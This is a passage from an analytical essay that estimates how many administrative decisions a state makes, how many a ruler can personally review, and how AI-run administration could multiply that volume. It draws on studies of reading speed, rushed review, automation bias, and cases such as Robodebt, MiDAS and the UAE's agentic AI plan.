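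32 + 27 + 5 + 9 + 37 + 9 + 60 + 40 + 0.6 ≈ 220 per 1,000,

and 220 × 50,000 gives 11 million decisions a year. The Dutch rate for fines and the American rate for contracts would raise this to

32 + 27 + 5 + 9 + 37 + 9 + 60 + 440 + 18 = 637 per 1,000,

or about 32 million. Nearly all of the increase comes from traffic fines.

Monthly benefit calculations on the British pattern would add 1,160 × 50,000 = 58 million decisions a year, and medical claims on the Medicare pattern would add 3,200 × 50,000 = 160 million. With both, the state makes about 250 million decisions a year, and machines make almost all of them. The total for this imaginary country can thus be 11 million or 250 million, depending on its speed cameras, its health insurance and whether we count benefit calculations as decisions.

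These rates come from rich countries with elected governments, and some would be poor estimates for an autocracy. A closed dictatorship might receive hardly any visa applications from foreigners, but require its own citizens to get permission to leave the country or move to another city, which most European states don't. An estimate for a real autocracy should replace the visa and immigration rows with the permits it requires. The planning rate is probably a better guide, at least where people own their homes and the state controls building.

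### Why the top-down total is larger

A state of 50 million people would make 100 million decisions a year at the British estimate's rate of about two per resident, and 700 million at the Swedish rate of about 14. The lower bottom-up total of 11 million is about a ninth of the British-based figure and less than a sixtieth of the Swedish-based one.

The real gap is wider, because the bottom-up total includes the police and local councils and the British estimate does not. Of the fields in the table, only immigration, visas, disability benefits and Universal Credit claims fall within the British estimate's intended scope. These total 105 per 1,000, or about 5 million decisions, so some 95 million must come from fields missing from the table.

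Figures for two of the missing fields, driving licences and tax assessments, are easy to find. The British licensing agency issues 12.5 million driving licences a year, or about 180 per 1,000 residents. At that rate, the imaginary state would issue 9 million. If each of its 40 million adults received a yearly tax assessment, as Swedish taxpayers do, that would add 40 million. These two additions would raise the lower total from 11 million to 60 million. Passports, pensions, vehicle registrations and company filings would close some of the remaining gap.

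Tax and driving licences get much less attention than immigration or policing, so a bottom-up total built only from the decisions people argue about would miss most of what a government does. The sum is a minimum, and it gets closer to the true total only as someone adds the very large, routine fields. The estimate of 100 million is a better guide to the overall size. The bottom-up count is far more useful for a particular field, because a ruler worried about detentions or contracts gains little from knowing how many people renewed a driving licence.

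The two methods could also produce similar totals by accident. Adding the 58 million benefit calculations to the 32 million would give 90 million, which is close to 100 million, but the British estimate leaves out those monthly calculations.

### Decisions that leave no public record

None of these totals includes decisions that a state keeps secret, such as whose phone to tap, whom to put on a watchlist or which official to investigate. A few governments publish some numbers. The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence reported 291,824 targets in 2024 under Section 702, a law that lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad. A court approves the general procedures once a year but not each target, so analysts make almost all of the individual choices.

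Britain limits delegation for some decisions. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister normally has to decide personally whether to issue an interception warrant to an intelligence agency, and a judge then has to approve it. This is an exception to the usual rule that an official can act in the minister's name, and it is practical only because the state needs few enough of these warrants for ministers to consider them.

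Elsewhere, outsiders depend on leaks. *The Karakax List* analyses a leaked document meant to help officials decide whom to release among 311 people from one county in Xinjiang who had been in the camps and had relatives abroad. The document has 665 rows, and the rows for one person differ mainly in the final verdict. A researcher who counted rows would get more than twice as many cases as people, and couldn't be sure which verdict the officials carried out. IFEX describes another leaked list, from Aksu, which includes a Ms. T because the IJOP had flagged her for links to "sensitive countries". She had received four calls from a foreign number, which her sister answered when Human Rights Watch rang it.

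A leak usually gives only a minimum. Two leaks can sometimes give an estimate of the whole, by a method that biologists use to count fish. Suppose one leaked list has 300 names from a city, another has 200, and 20 names are on both. The second list then contains 20 out of 300, or one fifteenth, of the people on the first. If it contains the same share of everyone under surveillance, the total is

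300 × 200 ÷ 20 = 3,000.

The method fails if the lists are not independent. If both lists came from an office that watched journalists, they would overlap heavily and the estimate would be much too low. The method also can't be used on the Karakax and Aksu lists, because they cover different places.

A ruler can demand files that outsiders never see, but only if the files exist. For years the US Federal Bureau of Investigation broke into homes and offices without a warrant. The Church Committee, a Senate inquiry that reported in 1976, found that the bureau had kept the authorisations under a procedure called "Do Not File". The head of a field office put a memo in his safe and destroyed it after the next internal inspection. Officials had deliberately arranged the records so that neither Congress nor a later president could count the break-ins. When the committee asked for a total, the bureau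 could offer only a partial reconstruction of at least 238 break-ins against 14 domestic targets between 1942 and 1968.

These are also the decisions that a ruler has most reason to check. A wrongly refused permit harms the applicant but barely affects the ruler, whereas a security chief who secretly taps the defence minister's phone could be collecting material for blackmail or preparing a coup. Nobody enters the wiretap order in the register, so it isn't part of V, and a ruler who had read every registered decision would calculate his coverage as 100%.

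One remedy is to compare records kept by different people, such as the police's warrants and the telephone company's record of the interceptions its equipment carried out. This can also fail, because interceptions can be hidden from the company. *The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) describes how intruders tapped the phones of the Greek prime minister and about a hundred other people, many of them senior officials, in 2004 and 2005. They planted software in Vodafone Greece's exchanges that used the built-in interception functions and hid the taps from the company's staff. No warrant existed, and the exchanges' management system showed nothing unusual. Engineers found the software only after an update to it stopped customers' text messages from arriving. Investigators later suspected a foreign intelligence service, so the taps may not have been ordered by any Greek official,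 but the prime minister could not have learned that from his government's files.

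## Estimating how much one person can review

However many decisions a state makes, its ruler has only 525,600 minutes in a year. The worked examples so far generously assume that he spends 180,000 of those minutes on review, and that he can check a summary in one minute and a file in ten.

### The hours left for reading

A ruler who spends seven hours a day sleeping and two on meals, washing and dressing has 15 hours left. Suppose audiences, ceremonies and travel take five of those, and he loses 65 days a year to illness, festivals, long journeys and rest. He then has ten hours a day on 300 days, which gives the 180,000 minutes.

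A ruler who spent 180,000 minutes a year on review would be reading about other people's permits and pensions for about a third of all the hours in the year. Somebody else would have to choose the ministers, settle the budget and deal with foreign governments. That is close to the most one person could do. Even if he read for fourteen hours every day, he would reach only 306,600 minutes, 1.7 times as many, and he would be reading poorly by the end.

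Chief executives' schedules offer a more realistic comparison. For *How CEOs Manage Time*, Porter and Nohria (2018) followed 27 heads of large companies for thirteen weeks each, while assistants recorded the executives' activities in 15-minute blocks. The executives worked an average of 62.5 hours a week but spent only 28% of that time, or 17.5 hours, alone. Over 50 weeks, that comes to 52,500 minutes, less than a third of the assumed 180,000. More than half of their time alone came in stretches of an hour or less.

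Companies differ from states, and executives may hold so many meetings because they learn more from people than from paper. Philip II, who preferred paper, very probably read for more than 17.5 hours a week. But the executives also needed their time alone for planning and correspondence, so they couldn't have spent all of it checking their subordinates' decisions. Three hours a day on 300 days a year, or 54,000 minutes, seems a fair middle estimate for a hard-working ruler who also has to govern. A ruler who dislikes reading files might review for one hour a day on 250 days, or 15,000 minutes.

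### What fits into each depth of review

Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies of 18,573 people and found an average silent reading speed of 238 words a minute for English non-fiction. Most adults read between 175 and 300. Psychologists had long given 300 as the normal speed. The table shows how much text the average reader can read at each depth, and how many reviews fit into 180,000 minutes.

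| Depth | Time | Words | Reviews a day | Reviews a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A glance | 5 seconds | 20 | 7,200 | 2.16 million |
| A summary | 1 minute | 238 | 600 | 180,000 |
| The file | 10 minutes | 2,380 | 60 | 18,000 |
| Deciding afresh | 2 hours | 28,560 | 5 | 1,500 |

The estimate of sixty files a day matches the most that Yongzheng said he received on his busiest days. Hongwu's 207 memorials a day fall between the number of files and the number of summaries one person could review in a day.

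Twenty words are enough for a name, an amount of money and the outcome. In ten minutes, the ruler can read about five single-spaced pages if he never stops to think, or two and a half if he spends half the time thinking. A patent application of 120 pages, at 500 words a page, takes more than four hours to read once, so for some decisions he could read only the first few pages of the file in ten minutes.

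The average of 238 words a minute is probably too fast for checking anything. Brysbaert included only reading for comprehension or pleasure, and left out proofreading and studying a text for facts. He also describes some older tests that come closer to review, in which students read short paragraphs and marked a word that didn't belong. They read about 309 words a minute when the texts were easy enough for an eleven-year-old. With college-level texts, students averaged 154 words a minute in 1928 and 130 in 1978. At those last two speeds, a person would read only 1,300 to 1,540 words in ten minutes.

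Most of the people in these studies were also university students, and rulers are usually older. In one comparison that Brysbaert reports, students read 248 words a minute and people from outside the university read 218. Reading slows further in old age. A ruler who has his papers read to him, as Chinese emperors often did, takes in even less, since people read English aloud at about 183 words a minute.

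President Kennedy said he could read far faster, at up to 1,200 words a minute, and later presidents took courses in speed reading, according to Ness Labs' *The speed reading fallacy*. But Brysbaert cites a research review that concluded that nobody can read more than 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding. Kennedy may well have covered 1,200 words a minute, but he was probably skimming.

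It is less clear how long anyone can keep up a normal reading speed. Brysbaert suspected that people read faster in short tests than in long ones, but the data did not support this. However, the longest study asked people to read for only 80 minutes at a time, in five different conditions, and nobody tested ten hours a day for 300 days. Naito allows for a decline by distinguishing a reviewer's maximum capacity from his effective capacity, which can be lower when he is tired or overloaded.

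Two hours may be enough to decide a benefit claim afresh, but it is short for anything technical. American patent examiners spend about 19 hours on an average application (Frakes and Wasserman, 2014, *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*). A ruler who spent that long on each case would decide 158 a year instead of 1,500.

All four depths also leave out what happens after the ruler finds a mistake. Naito divides the time for each item into working out what kind of statement it is, judging it, and acting on the judgement. Suppose 2% of files are wrong and each error takes the ruler an hour to put right, because he has to question the official and write a new order. The average file then takes

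10 + 0.02 × 60 = 11.2 minutes,

and he gets through about 16,100 a year instead of 18,000. If 10% are wrong, the average rises to 16 minutes and the total falls to 11,250. A ruler with bad officials can therefore check fewer of their decisions than a ruler with good ones.

### What happens when reviewers hurry

A ruler could raise all these totals by spending less time on each case. Naito cites patent examiners as a warning against this. They provide unusually good evidence of its effects because the US Patent Office cuts the time they get for each application by 10% to 15% with every promotion. In artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, an examiner on a low grade gets 45.1 hours and one on the top grade gets 23.4. For compound tools, one of the simplest, the figures are 19.7 and 10.2.

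Frakes and Wasserman collected 1.4 million applications the office had finished with by July 2012 and matched them to the careers of about 9,000 examiners. Supervisors generally hand out applications at random within a group, so senior examiners don't get the better ones. The researchers compared each examiner with the same person at earlier grades, because the people who get promoted might have been more lenient from the start.

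As examiners were promoted from the lower grade to the top one, their review time roughly halved and the share of applications they granted rose by 9 to 19 percentage points, depending on the statistical controls. The average grant rate was 68%. Examiners with less time also made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take the longest to justify, and the patents they granted were renewed and cited less often.

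Near the top of the scale, examiners also gain the right to sign decisions without a supervisor's approval, which could itself make them more lenient. But in the simplest version of the analysis, 13.5 of the 19 points came before examiners had any such right. A more serious gap is that nobody checked the extra patents individually for validity. Frakes and Wasserman infer that many were invalid, assuming that examiners with enough time usually decide correctly.

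Hurried examiners grant more applications because the law requires them to grant any application they can't give a reason for refusing. If officials' decisions stand unless the ruler objects, he will likewise approve more of them when he has less time. We can't estimate from the study how many more, because even its most hurried examiners had ten hours for each case, sixty times as long as the ruler has for a file.

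When the default is to refuse, reviewers who rush end up refusing. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a system used by Cigna, a large American health insurer. The system checked each claim against a list of the tests and treatments Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If there was no match, it marked the claim for refusal, and a company doctor signed the refusals in batches. According to internal records, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor refused 121,000, which would have taken her about 40 hours at that speed.

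At 238 words a minute, a person reads fewer than five words in 1.2 seconds. Former employees said the doctors never opened the files, and one said it took ten seconds to do fifty. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. The company said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it refused payment only after patients had received care.

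If the former employees are right, this was review in name only, and 1.2 seconds is how long it takes to sign. At that rate, the ruler could sign 9 million decisions a year in his 180,000 minutes, four times the number he could glance at. The records don't show how many of the refusals were wrong. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so a low number of successful appeals would be weak evidence that the refusals were right. ProPublica describes one man who kept appealing over a $350 vitamin D blood test. A second company doctor upheld the refusal, but an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

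Cigna made the actual choices when it decided what to put on the list, as with the table of rates behind the rent claim. When it considered adding a nerve test in 2014, its officials estimated that this would lead to more than 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million.

### Errors that hardly ever occur

A reviewer with plenty of time can also fail because he has stopped expecting to find anything. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools in pictures made of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

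Other researchers have since found the same pattern many times. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of bags, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that the pattern also holds for trained radiologists and airport security officers.

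Some errors in government are probably as rare as this. In the earlier example, 2% of a province's permits were wrong, and a ruler who read 18,000 files spotted all 360 errors in them. If he instead misses 30% of the errors, as people did with the rarest tools, he finds 252 and lets 108 through.

Fewer errors get past him when his officials are careful, even though he misses a larger share of the ones they make. If 10% of the 18,000 files were wrong and he missed 16% of the errors, 288 would get past him. If only 1% were wrong and he missed 30%, 54 would.

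Applying these percentages to files is speculative. Someone searching a picture has to decide when to give up, whereas a reader can go through a file to the end. Many misses in the experiments also come from answering too quickly. People catch most of these in simple displays if they can correct their last answer, but this helped little with realistic X-ray images of luggage. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses for rare targets in medical images, even among novices, perhaps because its task was fairly easy. For a ruler, the most likely equivalent is reading the thousandth identical-looking permit of the month less attentively than the first.

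Most attempts to fix the problem have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including a forced delay before answering and an eye tracker that showed people which parts of the display they hadn't looked at. Planting extra targets worked better. In the paper's first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, a tenth of which contained a T. They found more of the real Ts, and false alarms stayed rare, when the researchers added 50 displays with feedback. In the version that spread these added displays through the session, most or all of them contained a T.

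A ruler's staff could likewise plant faulty files among the real ones, which would improve his reading as well as test it. But at Becker's ratio, one file in six would be a plant, so only 15,000 of his 18,000 files would be real. The benefit also depended on how closely the planted targets resembled the real ones. Practising on forged signatures may help a ruler notice other forged signatures without helping him notice that a surveyor took a bribe.

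### Checking a machine's recommendations

When software recommends each decision, the reviewer sees an answer before forming his own. Governments often treat such a reviewer as a safeguard. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object in *Humanwashing* that the phrase "human in the loop" implies safety without specifying what the human does.

Their main evidence is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024), a review that pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Here g is the difference in standard deviations, and researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. The losses came in tasks where people had to decide something. The combination did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed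 people (g = −0.54).

So a ruler who overrules a machine that decides better than he does will probably make its decisions worse on average. But the same review found that people with AI did considerably better than people alone. A ruler may also care about more than average accuracy. He might accept a few more mistakes about pensions for a real chance of noticing that the system has begun to favour one minister's relatives. The experiments didn't test for this, and the AI systems in them were much weaker than today's.

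Reviewers also follow wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025), 44 doctors in Pakistan were given six written cases to diagnose with suggestions from a language model. For half of the doctors, three of the six suggestions contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for those who got correct suggestions. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

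All of the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, so a warning that the machine can be wrong was evidently not enough. The sample is small, and comparing good advice with bad doesn't show how the doctors would have done with no advice. The test was also easier than government would be in one respect, because half of the suggestions in the second group were wrong. That gave an alert doctor plenty of reasons to become suspicious, while a ruler who had seen a thousand sound recommendations in a row would have no reason to doubt the next one.

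Working with a machine for months may also make people worse at working without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) covers four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so changes in workload or patients may explain part of the drop. If the effect is real, a ruler who reads only machine-written summaries could lose his ability to judge a file, which he would need to check the summaries.

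### Would an expert ruler be faster?

A ruler with twenty years of experience may object that these figures describe students and clerks. He knows which budget lines are usually padded and which governor always exaggerates the harvest, so he doesn't need to read the rest.

An experienced reader can skip the standard paragraphs, and may learn more from one wrong number than a beginner learns from ten pages. The Patent Office seems to assume that experience speeds up review, since it gives its most senior examiners half the time. Yet those examiners granted more patents after each cut in their time, even when Frakes and Wasserman allowed for years of experience. Experience did seem to help a little later on. By examiners' fifth or sixth year on the top grade, their grant rate was about 2 percentage points lower than in their first year there, which reversed a small part of the earlier rise.

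Evidence on how well experts catch rare errors is mixed. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* gives some support to the objection, but *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. Both groups do one kind of search all day, often for years.

A ruler rarely has that advantage. He may be an expert on the army, or on the few dozen officials he has known since his youth, but he also has to check planning permissions, medical assessments and software contracts, and in most of these fields he is a beginner. His officials will also learn what he looks for. Once they know that he always checks the harvest figures, they will make sure those figures are in order, and he will need to read the rest of the file after all.

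Suppose that expertise nevertheless cuts the time for a file from ten minutes to four without loss of quality. The ruler could then review 45,000 files a year instead of 18,000. But if he also read for three hours a day instead of ten, he would review only 13,500, fewer than he did at the slower pace.

### Low, middle and high values

No single estimate of review capacity is reliable, because the hours a ruler spends reviewing depend partly on temperament and no study has measured how long a head of state needs to check a file. The three time budgets give the following yearly totals.

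| Time budget | Minutes a year | Glances | Summaries | Files | Cases decided afresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: 1 hour on 250 days | 15,000 | 180,000 | 15,000 | 1,500 | 125 |
| Middle: 3 hours on 300 days | 54,000 | 648,000 | 54,000 | 5,400 | 450 |
| High: 10 hours on 300 days | 180,000 | 2.16 million | 180,000 | 18,000 | 1,500 |

Each row is calculated as if he spent all his time at one depth of review, but in practice he would mix depths. With the middle budget, he could read 30,000 one-minute summaries, open 1,800 of the files behind them, and have 6,000 minutes left to decide 50 cases afresh.

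The time for one review is also uncertain. If a careful reader needs 20 minutes for a file and an expert needs four, the total ranges sixtyfold, from 750 files a year for a careful ruler on the low time budget to 45,000 for an expert on the high one. Both extremes are unlikely because they require review speed and available time to be both at their lowest or both at their highest. A few thousand files a year is the most believable figure for a ruler who also has other duties.

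The high budget of 180,000 minutes is still the most useful for estimating the share of decisions the ruler could review, because it is the most generous to him. If the share is tiny even then, his working habits aren't the reason. Anyone who thinks ten hours a day is absurd can multiply the result by 0.3 to get the middle value, or divide it by twelve to get the low one.

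## How far AI-run administration could raise the volume

The number of decisions a state makes can change, while its ruler's reading time is nearly fixed. An AI-run administration could, in principle, make the same decisions that clerks make now, which would leave V, the yearly number of decisions, unchanged. For example, an office that issues 1,000 permits a year would still issue 1,000 after a machine took over the work.

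AI lowers the cost of making one more decision. Suppose a clerk costs $50,000 a year, works 1,600 hours and spends half an hour on each case. She decides 3,200 cases a year at about $16 each, which gives the state a reason to leave people alone unless they ask for something. A machine that decides a case for a few cents removes that reason. The state can then reassess people more often, split one decision into several narrower ones, and make decisions nobody requested. Applicants can also use AI to send the state more work.

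### Reopening old cases

Australia's benefits agency, Centrelink, has compared the incomes people declare with their tax records since 1991, but its staff had time to investigate only about 20,000 mismatches a year. In July 2016 it launched a system that the media soon called Robodebt. The system generated about 20,000 letters a week, according to *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*, a 2017 paper by Meers, Durvasula and colleagues from the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office. The department that ran Centrelink expected to carry out around 783,000 assessments in the financial year 2016–17, about 39 times the earlier annual figure.

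Most of the evidence suggests that actual debts rose less than the number of letters, although an Australian Senate page describes the letters as "debt notifications". The first letter invited people to check their income details online, and only some of these cases ended in a debt. The 783,000 was also a forecast. The Senate report *Accountability and justice* estimates that the programme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. It ran for a little over four years, so this was roughly 100,000 people a year, about five times the number of mismatches that staff used to investigate annually. Fivefold is therefore a safer estimate of the rise in debts than the 52-fold rise suggested by the weekly number of letters.

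The agency achieved this scale by no longer having compliance officers gather pay records. Officers used to ask people for their payslips and, if necessary, order employers to hand over pay records. They could spread a year's income evenly across the year only after trying everything else. Under the new system, people had to find their own payslips, from up to six financial years back, and the system averaged their income if they didn't. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims a benefit for the other half. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing, so the system calculates that she owes money. Meers and colleagues call the decision to accept averaged income "fundamental to the efficiency and scale of the system". The *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* found that averaging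 was neither accurate nor lawful, and the government reduced the debts based on it to zero.

Robodebt was ordinary software, and it could run at this scale because both sets of records were already numbers. Reassessing a disability claim or a refugee's case means reading doctors' letters and interview notes, which until recently only people could do. AI systems that read such documents could reassess these cases frequently too.

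Reassessing people more often doesn't necessarily do more harm. Suppose an office decides a benefit once a year and gets 2% of cases wrong. The average claimant spends 0.02 × 12 = 0.24 months a year on the wrong payment. If a machine decides every month with the same error rate, and each month's errors are independent, the average is still 12 × 0.02 × 1 = 0.24 months, because there are twelve times as many wrong decisions but each lasts a twelfth as long. Monthly decisions might be better, because payments would adjust sooner to a lost job or a new baby. But the errors in Robodebt weren't independent. The same formula would have produced wrong results for the same casual workers every month, and anyone objecting would have had to do so twelve times a year.

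### Decisions nobody requested

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013. MiDAS compared claims with employers' records, sent a questionnaire to anyone whose records didn't match, and could find the person guilty of fraud if no satisfactory answer arrived within about ten days. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer used. People found guilty had to repay the benefit and pay a penalty of up to four times the amount, with interest.

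*IEEE Spectrum* reported in 2018 that the number of people suspected of fraud rose about fivefold after the system started. The agency later reviewed 22,427 findings that the computer had made alone and reversed 93% of them. It also reviewed about 31,000 findings in which staff had played some part and found 44% of them wrong. The error rate was much lower when staff were involved, but still high, and the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways.

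People don't apply for fraud findings, so the number of applications doesn't limit how many a state can make. A state that relies on investigators usually opens a case when something looks wrong, but a machine can open one on everybody.

China came close to this during the Covid pandemic, when software gave residents a green, yellow or red health code that determined whether they could travel or enter buildings. In June 2022, depositors who had lost access to their savings at several rural banks in Henan found their codes had turned red, which kept them from protesting in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital. The city's disciplinary authority said that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors without authorisation, and punished five of the officials. A few local officials had used a system that made an enormous number of routine decisions to confine people they found inconvenient. The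 misuse came to light because the victims shared their experiences online.

Unrequested decisions can also be welcome. AutoGov, a feature of Abu Dhabi's services platform TAMM, renews certain licences before they expire, without a request, according to WAM's *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026). This probably adds little to V, because most holders would have applied anyway. V rises only by the number of licences that would otherwise have lapsed.

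### Finer decisions

Australian law bases many benefits on income in each fortnight, so Centrelink has to work out a new amount 26 times a year for anyone whose earnings vary, rather than once, as it would for an annual benefit. Meers and colleagues describe a tool that calculates the amount automatically when people enter their earnings, and they treat each result as an automated decision about that fortnight's payment.

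A state could also split one grant into many decisions, for example by approving or refusing each taxi ride and each hour of care for a disabled person instead of setting one yearly budget. If each person makes 200 requests a year, V rises 200-fold for that benefit, although each request takes less time to check than a whole budget.

A different kind of refinement leaves V unchanged but makes review harder. Suppose a country pays a million families according to a table of 50 rates, then replaces the table with a model that sets each family's amount from its rent, health and travel costs. The country still makes a million awards. A ruler could have checked the 50 rates in an afternoon, but now that amounts are set case by case, he has no comparable document showing what any particular family should get. The individual amounts may well be fairer, so a well-meaning government would be tempted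 to adopt them.

There is less evidence on how much finer-grained decisions would add to the volume than on how much reassessment would add, because totals are hard to compare when the unit being counted changes.

### Applicants who use AI

Applying for something takes time, which has held down the number of applications. Suppose somebody has one chance in ten of getting a $200 grant, so an application is worth $20 on average. If the form takes two hours and she values her time at $15 an hour, applying uses $30 worth of her time, so she doesn't apply. If an AI assistant cuts the work to five minutes, applying uses only $1.25 worth of her time, so she does.

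She may also apply more than once. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of success, five attempts give her a 67% chance of succeeding at least once. An office whose decisions vary from day to day therefore receives more applications and grants more of the ones it should refuse.

Naito reports that Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November. The figure covers only one month, and it was the trade press, not the patent office, that linked the surge to drafting with AI. The number of decisions won't rise at once, because Japan examines an application only if somebody requests and pays for an examination, and applicants have three years to do so. Companies may also file thousands of cheap applications and pursue only a few.

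Naito cites a study of more than two million scientific preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, in which researchers who adopted language models increased their output by 23.7% to 89.3%. In 2026, one preprint server began limiting each person to two submissions a month. Journals and patent offices can ration submissions this way, but a benefits office generally can't refuse to consider a claim because the claimant has already made two that month.

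Governments are also making it easier to apply. The United Arab Emirates plans to let people request services by talking to an assistant called Mira from March 2027. The assistant will focus first on work permits, passports, health care and education, according to *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (The National, 2026).

### The plan in the United Arab Emirates

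Mira is part of the most ambitious plan any government has announced for handing routine work to AI. In April 2026 the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, who is also the hereditary ruler of Dubai, said that half of the federal government's sectors and services would move to agentic AI (systems of AI agents) within two years, "for autonomous execution and decision-making". According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the government will assess ministers partly on how quickly they adopt agentic AI, which gives them a personal reason to automate before working out how decisions will be reviewed.

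The federal government has mostly been preparing. The project team was still identifying requirements in May, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI*. The government then introduced assistants for procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support, and in October it opened a laboratory where ministries can test agents before using them on the public. On 25 November the cabinet approved a strategy and a shared platform, FedAI, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). The strategy aims to halve the time that government operations take and improve the quality and accuracy of their output by 90%. Two days later the government announced its first 17 technology partners (Gokulan, *UAE's next AI leap*, 2026). The same day it announced agreements with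 nine companies to help train more than 80,000 federal employees, according to WAM's *In presence of Mansour bin Zayed, UAE government launches partnerships* (2026).

Individual emirates have reported more progress. In July, Ajman announced that it had renewed a trade licence using agentic AI, and called this the country's first such transaction. Dubai's electricity and water authority said it had made 16 of its 21 services autonomous in under 90 days. Thirteen of the 16 rely on a system for matching payments, so the total overstates how much decision-making has moved from people to software. WAM, the state news agency, reports that Abu Dhabi's TAMM processes 95% of requests "using AI", which could mean anything from sorting a request to deciding it.

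None of these announcements gives the number of decisions that agents have made, and half of the services could mean almost any share of the decisions. Straub and colleagues' list of 377 British services shows how large the difference can be. The median service handled about 44,000 transactions a year, so the smaller half together handled at most

188 × 44,000 ≈ 8.3 million,

which is under 1% of the total of 965 million. A government with a similar mix of services could meet a 50% target by automating less than 1% of its transactions or more than 99%.

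The government has set some limits. Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services* reports that officials consider about 30% of services too risky for AI. Omar Al Olama, the minister responsible for AI, calls any decision that affects a person's livelihood "a red line". Decisions on trade licences seem to cross that line, since a shopkeeper who loses a licence can't trade. Perhaps the agent may renew licences but must pass possible refusals to a person, though the minister didn't say. Every federal AI agent must also connect to a central system that logs its actions and reasoning, for AI systems and people to audit. The log will grow with every step an agent takes, even though most steps add nothing to V.

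Most of the plan replaces clerks with machines and would leave V about the same. The tax-auditing assistant is the most likely exception. A tax office can normally audit only a small share of taxpayers because auditors are expensive, just as Centrelink could check only 20,000 mismatches.

### Three totals for the United Kingdom

Filtering a list of the UK central government's services gave the low estimate of 143 million decisions a year, which is the base for three scenarios.

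In the mildest, machines make the same 143 million decisions. In the next, they remake every decision once a month, which gives 143 million × 12 ≈ 1.7 billion. Some decisions hardly need this, since a passport lasts ten years, but benefits, licences and tax codes could all change monthly. In the most extreme scenario, machines check each of the country's 69 million residents every day in ten fields, such as tax, benefits, driving, schooling and immigration status:

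69 million × 365 × 10 ≈ 252 billion.

A language model reads and writes text in pieces called tokens, each about three quarters of an English word on average. Suppose the model reads 10,000 tokens for each decision, about 7,500 words, and writes 1,000. The ruler would need half an hour just to read that much. If the state pays $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written, one decision costs

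(10,000 × $4 + 1,000 × $20) ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.06.

These prices are assumptions. Prices differ widely between models and can change within months, so anyone using the estimate should put current ones into the formula.

| Scenario | Decisions a year | Per resident | Clerks needed at 30 minutes each | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same decisions, by machine | 143 million | 2 | 45,000 | $8.6 million |
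| Every decision remade monthly | 1.7 billion | 25 | 540,000 | $103 million |
| Every resident checked daily in ten fields | 252 billion | 3,650 | 79 million | $15 billion |

Monthly decisions by human clerks would take about as many people as the whole British civil service employs, and daily checks would take more people than live in the country. At 6 cents a decision, machines could do even the daily checks for less than 1% of the roughly £1.3 trillion the British government spends each year, so cost alone would not prevent them.

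If an agent takes 200 steps on each case, and each step uses as many tokens as the single decision above, the cost per case rises to $12, not much less than the clerk's $16. The daily checks would then cost $3 trillion a year, well over the government's budget. But most daily checks wouldn't need a language model. An ordinary program can check whether a driving licence has expired for a tiny fraction of a cent, and pass only the unusual cases to a more expensive system.

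Handling complaints and false alarms could also cost more than the computing. If 1% of the monthly decisions lead to a complaint and each complaint takes an hour, the state needs about 10,700 clerks, who cost $536 million, five times the computing bill. If one daily check in a thousand raises a false alarm that takes an hour to clear up, the state needs 157,000 clerks. The state can avoid these costs by making it difficult to complain, as Centrelink in effect did when it left people to find six-year-old payslips.

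The figure of 252 billion is also a count of checks, and most of them would find everything in order. Like the British vehicle tax query, such a check doesn't count as a decision. If one check in a thousand leads to a fine, a suspended payment or a visit, the state makes 252 million decisions this way. The total approaches 252 billion only if people must pass the checks to do ordinary things, as Chinese residents needed a green code to enter a shop. The monthly scenario is therefore a more useful upper estimate for most governments, and the daily one describes a state where people must pass a check to do nearly anything.

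### Growth that compounds

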